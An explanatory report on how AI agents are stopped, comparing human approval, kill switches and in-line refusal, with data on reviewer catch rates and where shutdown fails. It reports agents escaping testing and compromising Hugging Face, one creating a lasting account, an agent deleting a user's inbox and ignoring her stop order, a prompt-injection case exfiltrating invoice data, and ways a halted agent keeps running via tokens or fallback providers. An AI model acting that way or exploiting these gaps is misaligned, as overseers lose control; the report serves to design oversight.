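# Human approval, kill switches and in-line refusal: how AI systems are stopped, how fast and by whom

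## What are the three ways of stopping an AI system, and how is their speed compared?

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, with access to tools that let it act as well as produce text. Agents edit files, run commands, query databases, send email and place orders. There are three ways to stop a wrong action. With human approval, a person approves or rejects each action before it happens. With system-level shutdown, which is what people usually mean by a kill switch, a person or an automatic trigger halts the whole running system from outside. With in-line refusal, software in the path of the action checks it and can decline it before it takes effect.

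The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts how about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped onto the open internet during testing in July 2026, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

Human approval and in-line refusal act before an action has any effect, but they delay every action they cover, including harmless ones. A shutdown causes no delay until someone uses it, but by then at least one harmful action has usually gone through. A time in seconds therefore measures how long useful work is delayed for approval and refusal, but how long harm continues for a shutdown.

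### The path of a tool call

Suppose an agent is tidying a customer database. The model cannot act on the database directly. It can only produce a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (say, one that deletes records) and fills in the arguments (which table, which dates). *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." An ordinary program called the harness runs the model, holds the passwords and keys, and carries out tool calls. It receives the request and passes the deletion command to the database, which deletes the records. The harness then returns the result to the model, which produces either another request or a final answer.

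So ordinary software controls the gap between a model's request and its effect. Perez bases a legal argument on this. Text in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect until a program executes it, and whoever controls that program can revoke a credential, close an account or cut a connection, whatever the model writes.

Two things limit the use of this gap. First, one tool call can contain many actions. A request to run a script is a single request, even if the script deletes a thousand files. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) cites a warning from the chipmaker NVIDIA that an application can no longer observe what happens once it hands control to a subprocess. Second, the customer does not always control the gap. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the work is usually complete before the customer's program receives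 the request. A check in the customer's harness is then too late to refuse the request, so the customer can only decide beforehand whether to enable the tool.

### Where each control acts

Human approval requires a person to decide on an action before the system carries it out. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes the usual sequence. Instead of running the tool, the harness records an interruption and saves the state of the run. Someone approves or rejects the pending action, and the run resumes from where it paused. Because the state is saved, the reviewer can take as long as they need.

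Human supervision differs from human approval, although "human oversight" often covers both. A supervisor watches a running system and can step in, but the system does not wait for permission to act. Engineers call approval "human-in-the-loop" and supervision "human-on-the-loop". In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries list live monitoring and interruption separately from mandatory approval. They also warn that agents can outpace human monitoring. Supervision belongs with shutdown in a comparison of speed, because the agent keeps acting until the supervisor notices a problem and steps in.

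A reviewer can approve an action before the agent is ready to take it. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes a short-lived pass for one exact action, which a reviewer grants while the agent is still preparing the work. A gate checks the pass at execution and marks it as used. The review still happens, but the wait comes earlier. This only helps when the details are known in advance, as with a finished report that has a fixed release time.

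In-line refusal puts an automatic check at the same point, before a tool call runs. The check may be a fixed rule, such as a spending limit, or a second model that evaluates the proposed call. Strands Agents' *Interventions*, documentation for a software kit for building agents, describes checks that can let the call proceed, deny it, send it back to the model with advice, alter it, or pass it to a person for approval. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a longer list of responses that includes narrowing an agent's permissions and deferring an action until some condition holds.

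In-line refusal has no standard name. OpenAI uses "guardrails", Uchibeke "pre-action authorization", and an article from ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, "intervention layer". Other common names are "pre-execution gate" and "inline enforcement". "Guardrail" is the loosest term because it also covers checks that don't block anything. OpenAI lets developers run an input guardrail in parallel with the main agent. This saves time, but the agent may have already started work when the result arrives, so the check can warn of a problem without preventing it. Similarly, in the Strands Agents kit, a "deny" that comes after the tool has run only produces a warning.

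The position of a check can determine whether it works. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested one rule, that an agent may not write data before a verification step has succeeded, by enforcing it in two places. In one version, software tracked which phase of the task the agent appeared to be in and limited its actions accordingly. The rate of unauthorised writes was 4.4%, against 4.3% with no enforcement, and task success fell to 20%. In the other version, the check sat at the point where the harness executes the call, and none of the 467 write calls went through before verification. The agent completed 49% of its tasks, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 46% without any check. The test covered only one model and one mechanical rule, and a program that can decide a rule exactly should allow no violations when it sits at the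 right point.

System-level shutdown acts on the whole running system. The trade publication TechTarget describes a kill switch as a control outside the model's reasoning loop that revokes the agent's credentials, isolates it from the network or ends its processes. An operator can trigger it with a button, or a circuit breaker can trigger it automatically, for instance when spending passes a limit. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, interim advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls for real-time monitoring by named people and, as a further measure, the ability to halt autonomous activity at once. Shutdown can range from pausing one session to cutting off everything, but someone or something must first notice a reason for it.

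### Misses, wrongful stops and broken controls

Every control can make two kinds of error. A miss occurs when the control lets a dangerous action through, as when a tired reviewer clicks "allow" on a destructive command. People grow less attentive when most of what they see is harmless, which researchers call approval fatigue. A wrongful stop occurs when the control blocks a harmless action or halts a healthy system, such as when a circuit breaker halts a payroll run because the month-end volume looked odd.

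Reducing needless stops tends to increase missed ones, and vice versa. This trade-off predates AI. Perez writes that Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise the emergency buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. ISACA describes the same trade-off for in-line checks, which reduce usefulness and trust if they are too aggressive and amount to after-the-fact oversight if they are too weak.

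Controls can also fail, for example when the service that evaluates the rules goes down, the reviewer is asleep or the network drops. A control is fail-closed if actions then stop and fail-open if they go ahead. Tallam traces the preference for failing closed to Saltzer and Schroeder's principles of secure design, which include fail-safe defaults and complete mediation (checking every access). In the specification by Uchibeke, whose company develops such a check, an unavailable authorisation service means a denial unless the operator has deliberately chosen otherwise. OpenAI gives similar advice for cyber security work when a review times out. Strands Agents lets the developer choose for each check, and recommends failing closed for security and failing open for functions such as logging, where a fault should not stop the work.

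Failing closed has a drawback that its advocates sometimes overlook. When the check goes down, harmless actions are held up too, so a fault in one small service wrongly stops the entire system. An operator under pressure may then switch the check off. TechTarget recommends that an agent enter a locked or limited mode when it can no longer receive a kill switch's stop command. The worst option is not to decide in advance what happens in such failures, and ISACA lists undefined behaviour in a degraded state as a separate failure point.

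### The stop-time formula

Stop time is the time from the first harmful action until no further harmful action takes effect. It helps to split it into four parts:

$$T_{\text{stop}} = t_{\text{detection}} + t_{\text{decision}} + t_{\text{propagation}} + t_{\text{completion}}$$

Detection lasts until a person or a monitor notices that something is wrong. Decision lasts while people work out whether the alarm is genuine and get someone with the authority to order a stop. The decision can take a long time even when the switch is within reach. Perez reports that in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked button beside them.

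Propagation is the time the command takes to reach every part of the system. Stopping a lead agent does not necessarily stop the sub-agents it has started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that the lead agent pass the shutdown on to its sub-agents, and that orphaned agents shut themselves down after a time limit. Completion covers actions already under way. Perez points out that a halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and that someone has to close each of them.

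If one agent performs a harmful action every $\tau$ seconds, it performs roughly $T_{\text{stop}}/\tau$ of them before the stop takes effect. Ten such agents do ten times the damage in the same period.

In an invented example, an agent wrongly alters one batch of customer records every 2 seconds. No batch is still running when the shutdown finishes, so completing work in progress adds no time. A monitor raises an alarm after 60 seconds, a person takes 1,800 seconds (half an hour) to verify it, and the shutdown takes 45 seconds to reach every process. The agent therefore stops after 1,905 seconds, having altered about 950 batches. With an automatic trigger that fires after 5 seconds and the same 45-second shutdown, it alters 25. The table adds an in-line check that takes half a second and a human reviewer who takes 10 seconds per batch.

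| Control (all figures invented) | Harmful batches before the stop | Time per harmless batch |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown after a person verifies | about 950 | 2 s |
| Shutdown by automatic trigger | 25 | 2 s |
| In-line check that recognises the error | 0 | 2.5 s |
| Human approval, if the reviewer sees the error | 0 | 12 s |

In the manual shutdown, the human decision takes up almost 95% of the stop time, so a faster switch would hardly help. Instant propagation would spare about 22 batches out of 950. When the trigger is automatic, propagation takes up nine-tenths of the total. But the half hour that automation removes was the protection against wrongful stops, so an operator who gives it up must trust the trigger or accept some false alarms.

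The in-line check adds half a second to each action, making it take a quarter longer even when nothing is wrong. Half a second is a cautious estimate for a simple rule. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds for his own check, though one that consults a second model may take longer. Human approval prevents the same damage but makes each batch take six times as long, and a reviewer would need nearly three hours to check 1,000 batches.

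The zeros in the table assume that the check recognises the error. Because the batches resemble one another, a check that misses one faulty batch will probably miss the next. If it can't recognise the error, the check only slows the damage a little, and the agent continues at one batch every 2.5 seconds until it is shut down. With a manual shutdown, that means about 760 altered batches.

### Why order matters more than speed for irreversible actions

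The comparison so far has treated all batches as equally harmful, whether or not anyone can repair them. With a good backup, 950 altered batches may take only an afternoon to restore. If each batch had sent a payment abroad, even the 25 that the automatic trigger doesn't stop could be permanent losses. Perez gives the example of an agent that sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Reversing a completed trade is slow, costly and incomplete.

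The formula is not much use for a single irreversible action. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, the harm is complete when the stop-time clock starts, so cutting the stop time from half an hour to one second saves nothing. A ten-minute review would save the database because it comes before the deletion, provided the reviewer or the check recognises what is about to happen.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) addresses this objection for an agent that writes software. The safety argument relies on taking the agent down once someone confirms that it is scheming, that is, covertly working against its operators. But detection and take-down take time, during which the agent's code can enter the product. The paper therefore proposes blocking the merge, the step that adds the code to the shared code base, until a review has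 passed, which makes a person's reaction speed less important. Some discoveries will still come after the merge, so the take-down includes a quarantine, in which engineers trace everything the agent has contributed since its last clean state and remove it from every build.

A check can lose this advantage if it comes too early. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can exploit systems that check permissions once, at start-up, and rely on that result for every later action. *ZeroGate* addresses the same weakness with a single-use pass, because permission to use a tool does not cover every request sent through it. The check has to examine the action about to happen, including its actual target and arguments.

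Not every action needs to wait for approval. If an agent makes a mistake while editing a draft under version control, someone can restore the earlier text in seconds, so delaying every edit would have little benefit. The agencies recommend that organisations classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require human approval where errors would be serious, as with system resets or the deletion of critical records. They also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

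## How well do people approve or reject an AI system's actions?

Reviewers often fail to recognise irreversible mistakes, and so fail to prevent them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which paid testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were asked to approve. In two smaller experiments, reviewers caught between 45% and 76% of bad requests, in short sessions where more than a third of the requests were bad. Catch rates depend heavily on what the screen shows and on the reviewer's workload.

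### How an approval step works

The harness first has to select which tool calls to hold. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order for doing this. Rules that forbid an action apply first, and nothing overrides them. Rules that allow low-risk actions come next, and a person decides on whatever remains. How finely designers sort actions by reversibility and impact matters a lot, because categories that are too coarse delay safe actions unnecessarily and ones that are too fine take a lot of work to maintain.

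Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to need approval by default for every file write and every shell command (an instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described this default when the company introduced an alternative in March 2026. In August, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans. A second model, called a reviewer model, now makes most of these decisions, and a person sees only some of them.

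The software that runs an agent has to enforce the wait for human approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but no software enforced her instruction. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming and carried on when she told it to stop.

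The reviewer usually sees the command, which may reveal little about its effect. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives this example in an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to the damage in 105 of the reports. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval that the user had switched on and 31 involved an uninformative prompt; some involved both. Since every report involved damage, the analysis can't be used to estimate how often review prevents it.

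Sometimes even an exact description of an action is not enough to judge whether to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

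The action that runs also has to be the one that was approved, so in the design by Hossain and colleagues, any change of tool, file or recipient after the review triggers a new check.

When nobody answers an approval request, the harness can fail closed, by holding or cancelling the action, or fail open, by treating silence as consent. Claude Code fails closed. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent stops and asks a person after the reviewer model has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session. If the agent has no screen on which to ask, the harness ends the process, which prevents the next action but may leave the job unfinished.

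### How often users say yes

Users of Claude Code approve nearly everything. Anthropic first gave the share as 93% and Anthropic later put it at 97%, from which the company infers that many people click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate is weak evidence for it. Let $d$ be the share of requests that are dangerous, $w$ the share of harmless requests that the reviewer wrongly rejects, and $m$ the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer misses. Then

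$$\text{approval rate} = (1-d)(1-w) + d\,m$$

When dangerous requests are rare, a reviewer who catches them all and one who misses them all can have almost the same approval rate. Suppose that 1% of requests are dangerous and both reviewers wrongly reject 2% of the harmless ones (both figures are invented). The first reviewer approves 97.0% of all requests and the second approves 98.0%.

Better evidence comes from what users do to avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written their own rule to allow shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any code run. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, so they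 don't approve everything, although a user can reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 107 software practitioners about permission requests. In it, 47.7% said that they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said that they had become less careful over time. One of the 18 practitioners interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so respondents are probably less careful than they reported. However, 76.6% said that they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect.

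Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code let the agent run without approvals more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Over a similar span, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

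Experienced users are thus moving from human approval to human supervision. Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether people stepped in when it mattered. In 17% of the interruptions that Anthropic classified, people stepped in because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who checks at the end of each turn will usually find an error within a minute. In January 2026, however, the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes.

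Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. It also estimates that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. If that is roughly right, most of the approvals that wear people out concern actions that someone could have undone. However, these figures rely on Claude's classifications of individual tool calls, made without information about the customers' wider systems.

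### How often reviewers catch a bad request

Anthropic ran the most direct test of approval fatigue. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the command. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's reviewer model blocked 89% of the same set.

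Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Psychologists call this kind of decline a loss of vigilance, in which people get worse at spotting a rare signal the longer they watch for it. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Anthropic also ran the study to support a change to its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful than an engineer whose database is at stake. Still, fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers rejected only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

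The approval prompt itself may be part of the explanation. Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval screen, 20 to each. Each volunteer approved or rejected 12 requests, half of which broke a rule the user had set. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact arguments. The third added the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and summarized their combined effect in one sentence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It did not indicate whether this was a violation.

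| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Reorganising the same facts seemed to help further, but after statistical adjustment the difference was 7.9 percentage points (95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse), so reorganising may have had no effect. When violations depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

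The better screens also made people reject more harmless requests, which matters more when dangerous requests are rare. If 10 of 1,000 requests were dangerous and the rates in the table carried over, moving from the first screen to the fourth would stop about three more dangerous actions but wrongly reject about 58 more harmless ones. That trade-off may be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for edits to a draft.

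The rates may not carry over to real use. On average, half the requests the volunteers saw contained a violation, which gave them good reason to stay alert. Real users may see hundreds of harmless requests between two dangerous ones. This could explain part of the gap between the 45% catch rate on the plainest screen and Anthropic's 13.6%, though the tasks and participants also differed.

Yan tested people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached and allowed 94.1% of those the task required. They spent 142 seconds on their decisions in total, or about eight seconds on each.

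The 59.6% is hard to interpret, because users may welcome an action they didn't request. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Approving the call may have been sensible rather than a lapse, though approving the post is harder to defend.

### Fewer prompts and misplaced trust

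Yan also tested whether fewer prompts would help tired reviewers. Another group of 35 people first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data. They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action.

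People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so the rules settled very little. When the overreaching actions then came back to them as prompts, they approved two-thirds, compared with 40% in the group without rules. The comparison is imperfect because Yan added participants to the rules group after the first random assignment and the rules changed which prompts each person saw. Still, it is evidence against the idea that cutting the number of prompts will by itself make people read the rest. Participants in every group reported a high degree of control, so their sense of control did not indicate how much overreach they had stopped.

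Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces even when there is evidence against it. It can affect a person's first task of the day, so reducing the number of approval prompts will not fix it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a defect with no outward sign. Participants were often highly confident when they missed the silent defects. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, or found evidence of it and misread it.

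A clearer display may even make reviewers more confident when they are wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new way of displaying an agent's steps on 12 people. They found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but when they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. Both figures are rough because the sample was so small. In contrast, Hossain and colleagues found that reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy better as the screen gave more evidence. One difference is that their fourth screen linked each stated effect to the recorded events behind it, so reviewers could check the summary.

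### One reviewer, 20 agents

A careful review takes time, and the supply of reviewers limits how much of it is available. In an invented example, 20 agents each ask for approval six times an hour, and a proper review takes 45 seconds. The work that arrives each hour is

$$20 \times 6 \times 45\ \text{s} = 5{,}400\ \text{s} = 90\ \text{minutes}$$

One person working without a break can review 80 of the 120 requests that arrive each hour, so the backlog grows by 40 an hour. After the first hour, a new request waits half an hour. By the end of an eight-hour day, 320 requests are in the queue, which is four more hours of work. The reviewer can avoid the backlog by cutting each review from 45 seconds to 30. This is tempting because 20 idle agents are easier to notice than the skipped 15 seconds of reading that would have exposed an error.

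After such a cut, whether a single reviewer could keep up might depend on the screen, judging by the decision times that Hossain and colleagues measured. On the plainest screen, where people approved 55% of unsafe requests, each decision took 16.3 seconds, so 120 decisions would take about 33 minutes. On the screen with the fewest unsafe approvals (24%), they would take about 66 minutes, too long for one reviewer to keep up even without breaks.

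Hiring a second reviewer would cut the load in the example to 45 minutes per person per hour, leaving some time for breaks and for requests that arrive in bunches. Holding only a third of the actions for review would be cheaper, since a single reviewer would then have 30 minutes of work an hour and could spend the full 45 seconds or longer on each request. This is safe only if the rules that release the other two-thirds rarely let a dangerous action through.

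### Why a rule that requires a reviewer is not enough

Laws and company policies often require human review without any evidence that it works. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. They expect people to judge when an algorithm is wrong and overrule it, but Green argues on empirical grounds that people cannot do this reliably. Green also argues that requiring ineffective review makes a faulty system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt a tool that it would otherwise have had to reject. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before using it, and the public would be able to review that case.

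Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), agree with much of the diagnosis but put more weight on the prior question of what the person is there to do. The person may be there to correct errors, slow a process down, treat the affected people with dignity or take responsibility for the result. These jobs need different powers, training and time. A policy that only requires a human specifies none of this, so lawmakers should define the role before they require it.

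Anthropic's 13.6% is a very poor result if the reviewer's job is to catch dangerous commands. It matters less if the job is to slow the agent down, because an agent that must wait for a click is slower even if the person clicks without reading. Approval also assigns responsibility, as when a manager signs off a payment, whether or not she has checked it. But if people are given responsibility without the time or information to exercise it, their approval mostly determines who gets blamed.

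Green wrote about algorithms that advise officials, but his first objection applies more strongly to agents. An official who reviews a risk score makes one decision about one case, while a person who reviews an agent makes many small decisions at a pace the agent sets. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) similarly concludes that the EU AI Act's oversight duties are ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

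### Testing the reviewer as well as the gate

In an approval step, a gate holds the action and a person decides whether to allow it. Either can fail, and a successful test of the gate is not evidence that the person decides well. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a software layer that checks a robot's actions before and while it carries them out. Across 1,000 simulated trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. They also tested whether the layer held high-risk actions for approval, but they simulated the human decisions at random.

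Random decisions are enough to test whether an approval gate blocks every unapproved action. But if a coin toss decided 100 dangerous requests, about 50 would be approved and go ahead, even though the gate blocked all the others. A company that reports only that no unapproved action ever ran has shown that its software works, but not how well people judge the requests.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, want institutions to make claims about their agents that a test can disprove. For example, a bank's claim that people control an agent by approving its actions should fail if the approval logs show people approving reflexively. The proposed measures include approval latency (the time from request to decision), the rejection rate and planted test cases.

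The time a reviewer takes to decide is easy to record and can expose the worst reviewing, since nobody reads a complicated command in one second. A long delay proves little, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. There is also no general threshold for a careful decision. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw only a short description took a median of 16 seconds and still approved more than half of the unsafe requests. The people in Yan's study averaged eight seconds and blocked more than half of the overreach, though their requests were simpler.

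When dangerous requests are rare, the rejection rate hardly depends on how many of them the reviewer catches. It is more useful for identifying reviewers who deserve a closer look, such as one who has rejected nothing in a month or one whose rejections stop every afternoon.

Planted cases measure the catch rate directly if there are enough of them. If a reviewer catches 10 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. With 50 out of 100, the range narrows to between 40% and 60%. The planted requests have to resemble the real dangers, including those that arise from several harmless-looking steps. The test should also count how many harmless requests the reviewer rejects, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by refusing everything. The harness must never carry out a planted action that a reviewer mistakenly approves, which is why Anthropic changed only the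 text that its testers saw. It makes sense to spread the cases across a working day, because a reviewer who does well on the first ten may do much worse on the fiftieth.

### What people notice that automatic checks miss

One clear advantage people have over automatic checks is that they may know things that aren't recorded anywhere in the system, such as a requirement they haven't stated. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 5% of interruptions, users had changed their requirements in the middle of a task.

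The same gap appears when a user's words could authorise more than the user meant. Anthropic describes an agent that was told to "cancel my job", searched a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The user can tell at a glance whether that is the right job. In most of the reviewer model's misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's shared history, but the person who made the request knows what it was meant to cover.

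Two-thirds of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed were less likely to grant a permission that did not fit the task, whatever kind of action it was. The testers in the large Anthropic experiment could not benefit from knowing the project, because the code was unfamiliar to them and the planted commands were dangerous in any context. They stopped only six commands that the reviewer model had let through. An engineer on her own project might have caught more, particularly commands that were harmless in general but wrong for that project.

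Only people who know the task have this advantage. The reviewer in the capacity example, who approves requests from 20 agents, may never have spoken to the people who gave those agents their tasks. She doesn't know that a customer has changed his mind since the morning, and she doesn't know the original instructions unless the screen shows them. Questions of intent should go to the person who gave the task, even if a security specialist is better at judging whether a command is dangerous.

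The timing of the question also matters, because a user who rejects a plan can correct a misunderstanding before the agent has taken dozens of steps based on it. In the sample that Anthropic analysed, when Claude Code stopped itself, it did so 35% of the time to offer a choice between approaches and 13% of the time to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic concedes that some of these questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

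An agent can't always tell from a plain "no" what the user objects to. If a user refuses a command to delete a folder, the agent may try to empty the folder instead, since it has learned only that one command was unacceptable. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that permission systems let people reject either a single action or an entire approach.

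## How does a system-level shutdown work, and how does it fail?

When a reviewer lets a bad action through, someone has to stop an agent that is already doing harm. Large AI systems have no single kill switch. They run across many computers, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), so companies are building several layers of controls. An operator can end the agent's process, revoke its credentials, cut its network access, stop the service that runs the model, or shut down the hardware. Doing only one of these often leaves something else running.

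In interim advice published in August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that stopping the agent's process may not be enough. Organisations may also need to restrict network access and cut the agent off from the infrastructure that runs its model, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

### Where an operator can halt an agent

Ending the agent's process, the running program that contains the harness, prevents any further tool calls from that program. An operating system can end a process by force in well under a second. A gentler stop takes as long as the operator allows for cleanup, and Kubernetes, a common system for running software on many machines, allows 30 seconds by default. Kubernetes also usually restarts programs that stop, so the agent may be back within seconds unless the operator removes the restart rule. Ending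 the process also doesn't stop work the agent has already handed over, such as a query on a database server, a job scheduled for midnight or a sub-agent on another machine.

Revoking the agent's credentials cuts off access for every copy of the agent that uses them, including any forgotten sub-agent. The process keeps running and can still change files on its own machine, but other services refuse its requests. A service that checks a central list will refuse the next request, but many services accept a signed token until it expires, without checking with the issuer. If tokens last an hour and the operator can't cancel them early, the agent may keep its access for up to an hour after the order to stop.

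The NCSC recommends giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime, which also limits this delay. It suggests that a proxy, a program between the agent and the outside service, could add the credential to each request so that the agent never holds it. An operator can then immediately cut the agent off at the proxy, even if the token is valid for another 50 minutes.

The agency also wants each agent to have its own identity. According to OpenAI, many workloads shared one credential for a software-package service in the research environment from which its agents later reached Hugging Face. An operator can't revoke a shared credential for one agent without cutting off the others. One agent had also created a lasting user account in that service. Revoking a credential doesn't remove accounts an agent created with it, so someone has to look for those separately.

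MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which works mainly at this point. An operator can use it to halt one request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Axios quotes the company's claim that the stop order works even if the agent tries to evade it. That seems plausible for credentials the product manages, but it probably can't block an access key that a developer pasted into a script.

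Cutting network access stops the agent from reaching any outside service, even if the operator doesn't know which credentials it holds. Local work continues, and so does any request that a remote service has already accepted. A new firewall rule can take effect in seconds, but some firewalls apply it only to new connections, so the operator also has to close the open ones. Cutting access is easier if few connections were allowed to begin with. The NCSC advises blocking network access by default and permitting only the connections an agent needs. It also warns that agents may find weaknesses in these controls, so it recommends several layers of isolation.

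The inference service, the set of servers that runs the model, often belongs to another company. If the provider blocks the agent there, the harness receives no further decisions from the model, but the block takes effect only when the harness next requests one. If the agent has just started a three-hour script that deletes old files, the script will run to the end unless someone stops it at another point in the system.

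The provider also has to recognise which requests belong to the agent. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* describes an automatic system that reviews a model's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. Its ability to do this depends on how the customer's software preserves context between requests. With some methods, the service can recognise that a request continues a stopped conversation and block it.

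Even a perfect block by one provider may not stop the agent, because the harness can switch to another model. The harness stores the task, the history of earlier steps and the keys to the customer's systems, and it can send all of this to a second provider. Some developers set up this switch in advance so that an outage doesn't interrupt their work, and the harness may be unable to tell a safety block from an outage. The operator therefore has to disable the fallback too, or halt the harness. If the model runs on the customer's own computers, no outside provider can stop it. The NCSC's strictest level of network restriction uses a local model, so an organisation that adopts it needs its own way to halt inference.

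Switching off the hardware ends everything on that machine almost at once, including other people's work. It also erases whatever was in memory, which investigators may need, and doesn't stop copies of the agent on other machines. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. An authority could stop a system by withholding the next licence, but the chips would run until the current one expired, which could take up to a day with daily licences. This would be far too slow and broad a way to stop a coding agent that is deleting the wrong folder. The think tank acknowledges that existing versions of the technology would need to be made harder to bypass and that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate.

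### Why an abrupt halt can do harm

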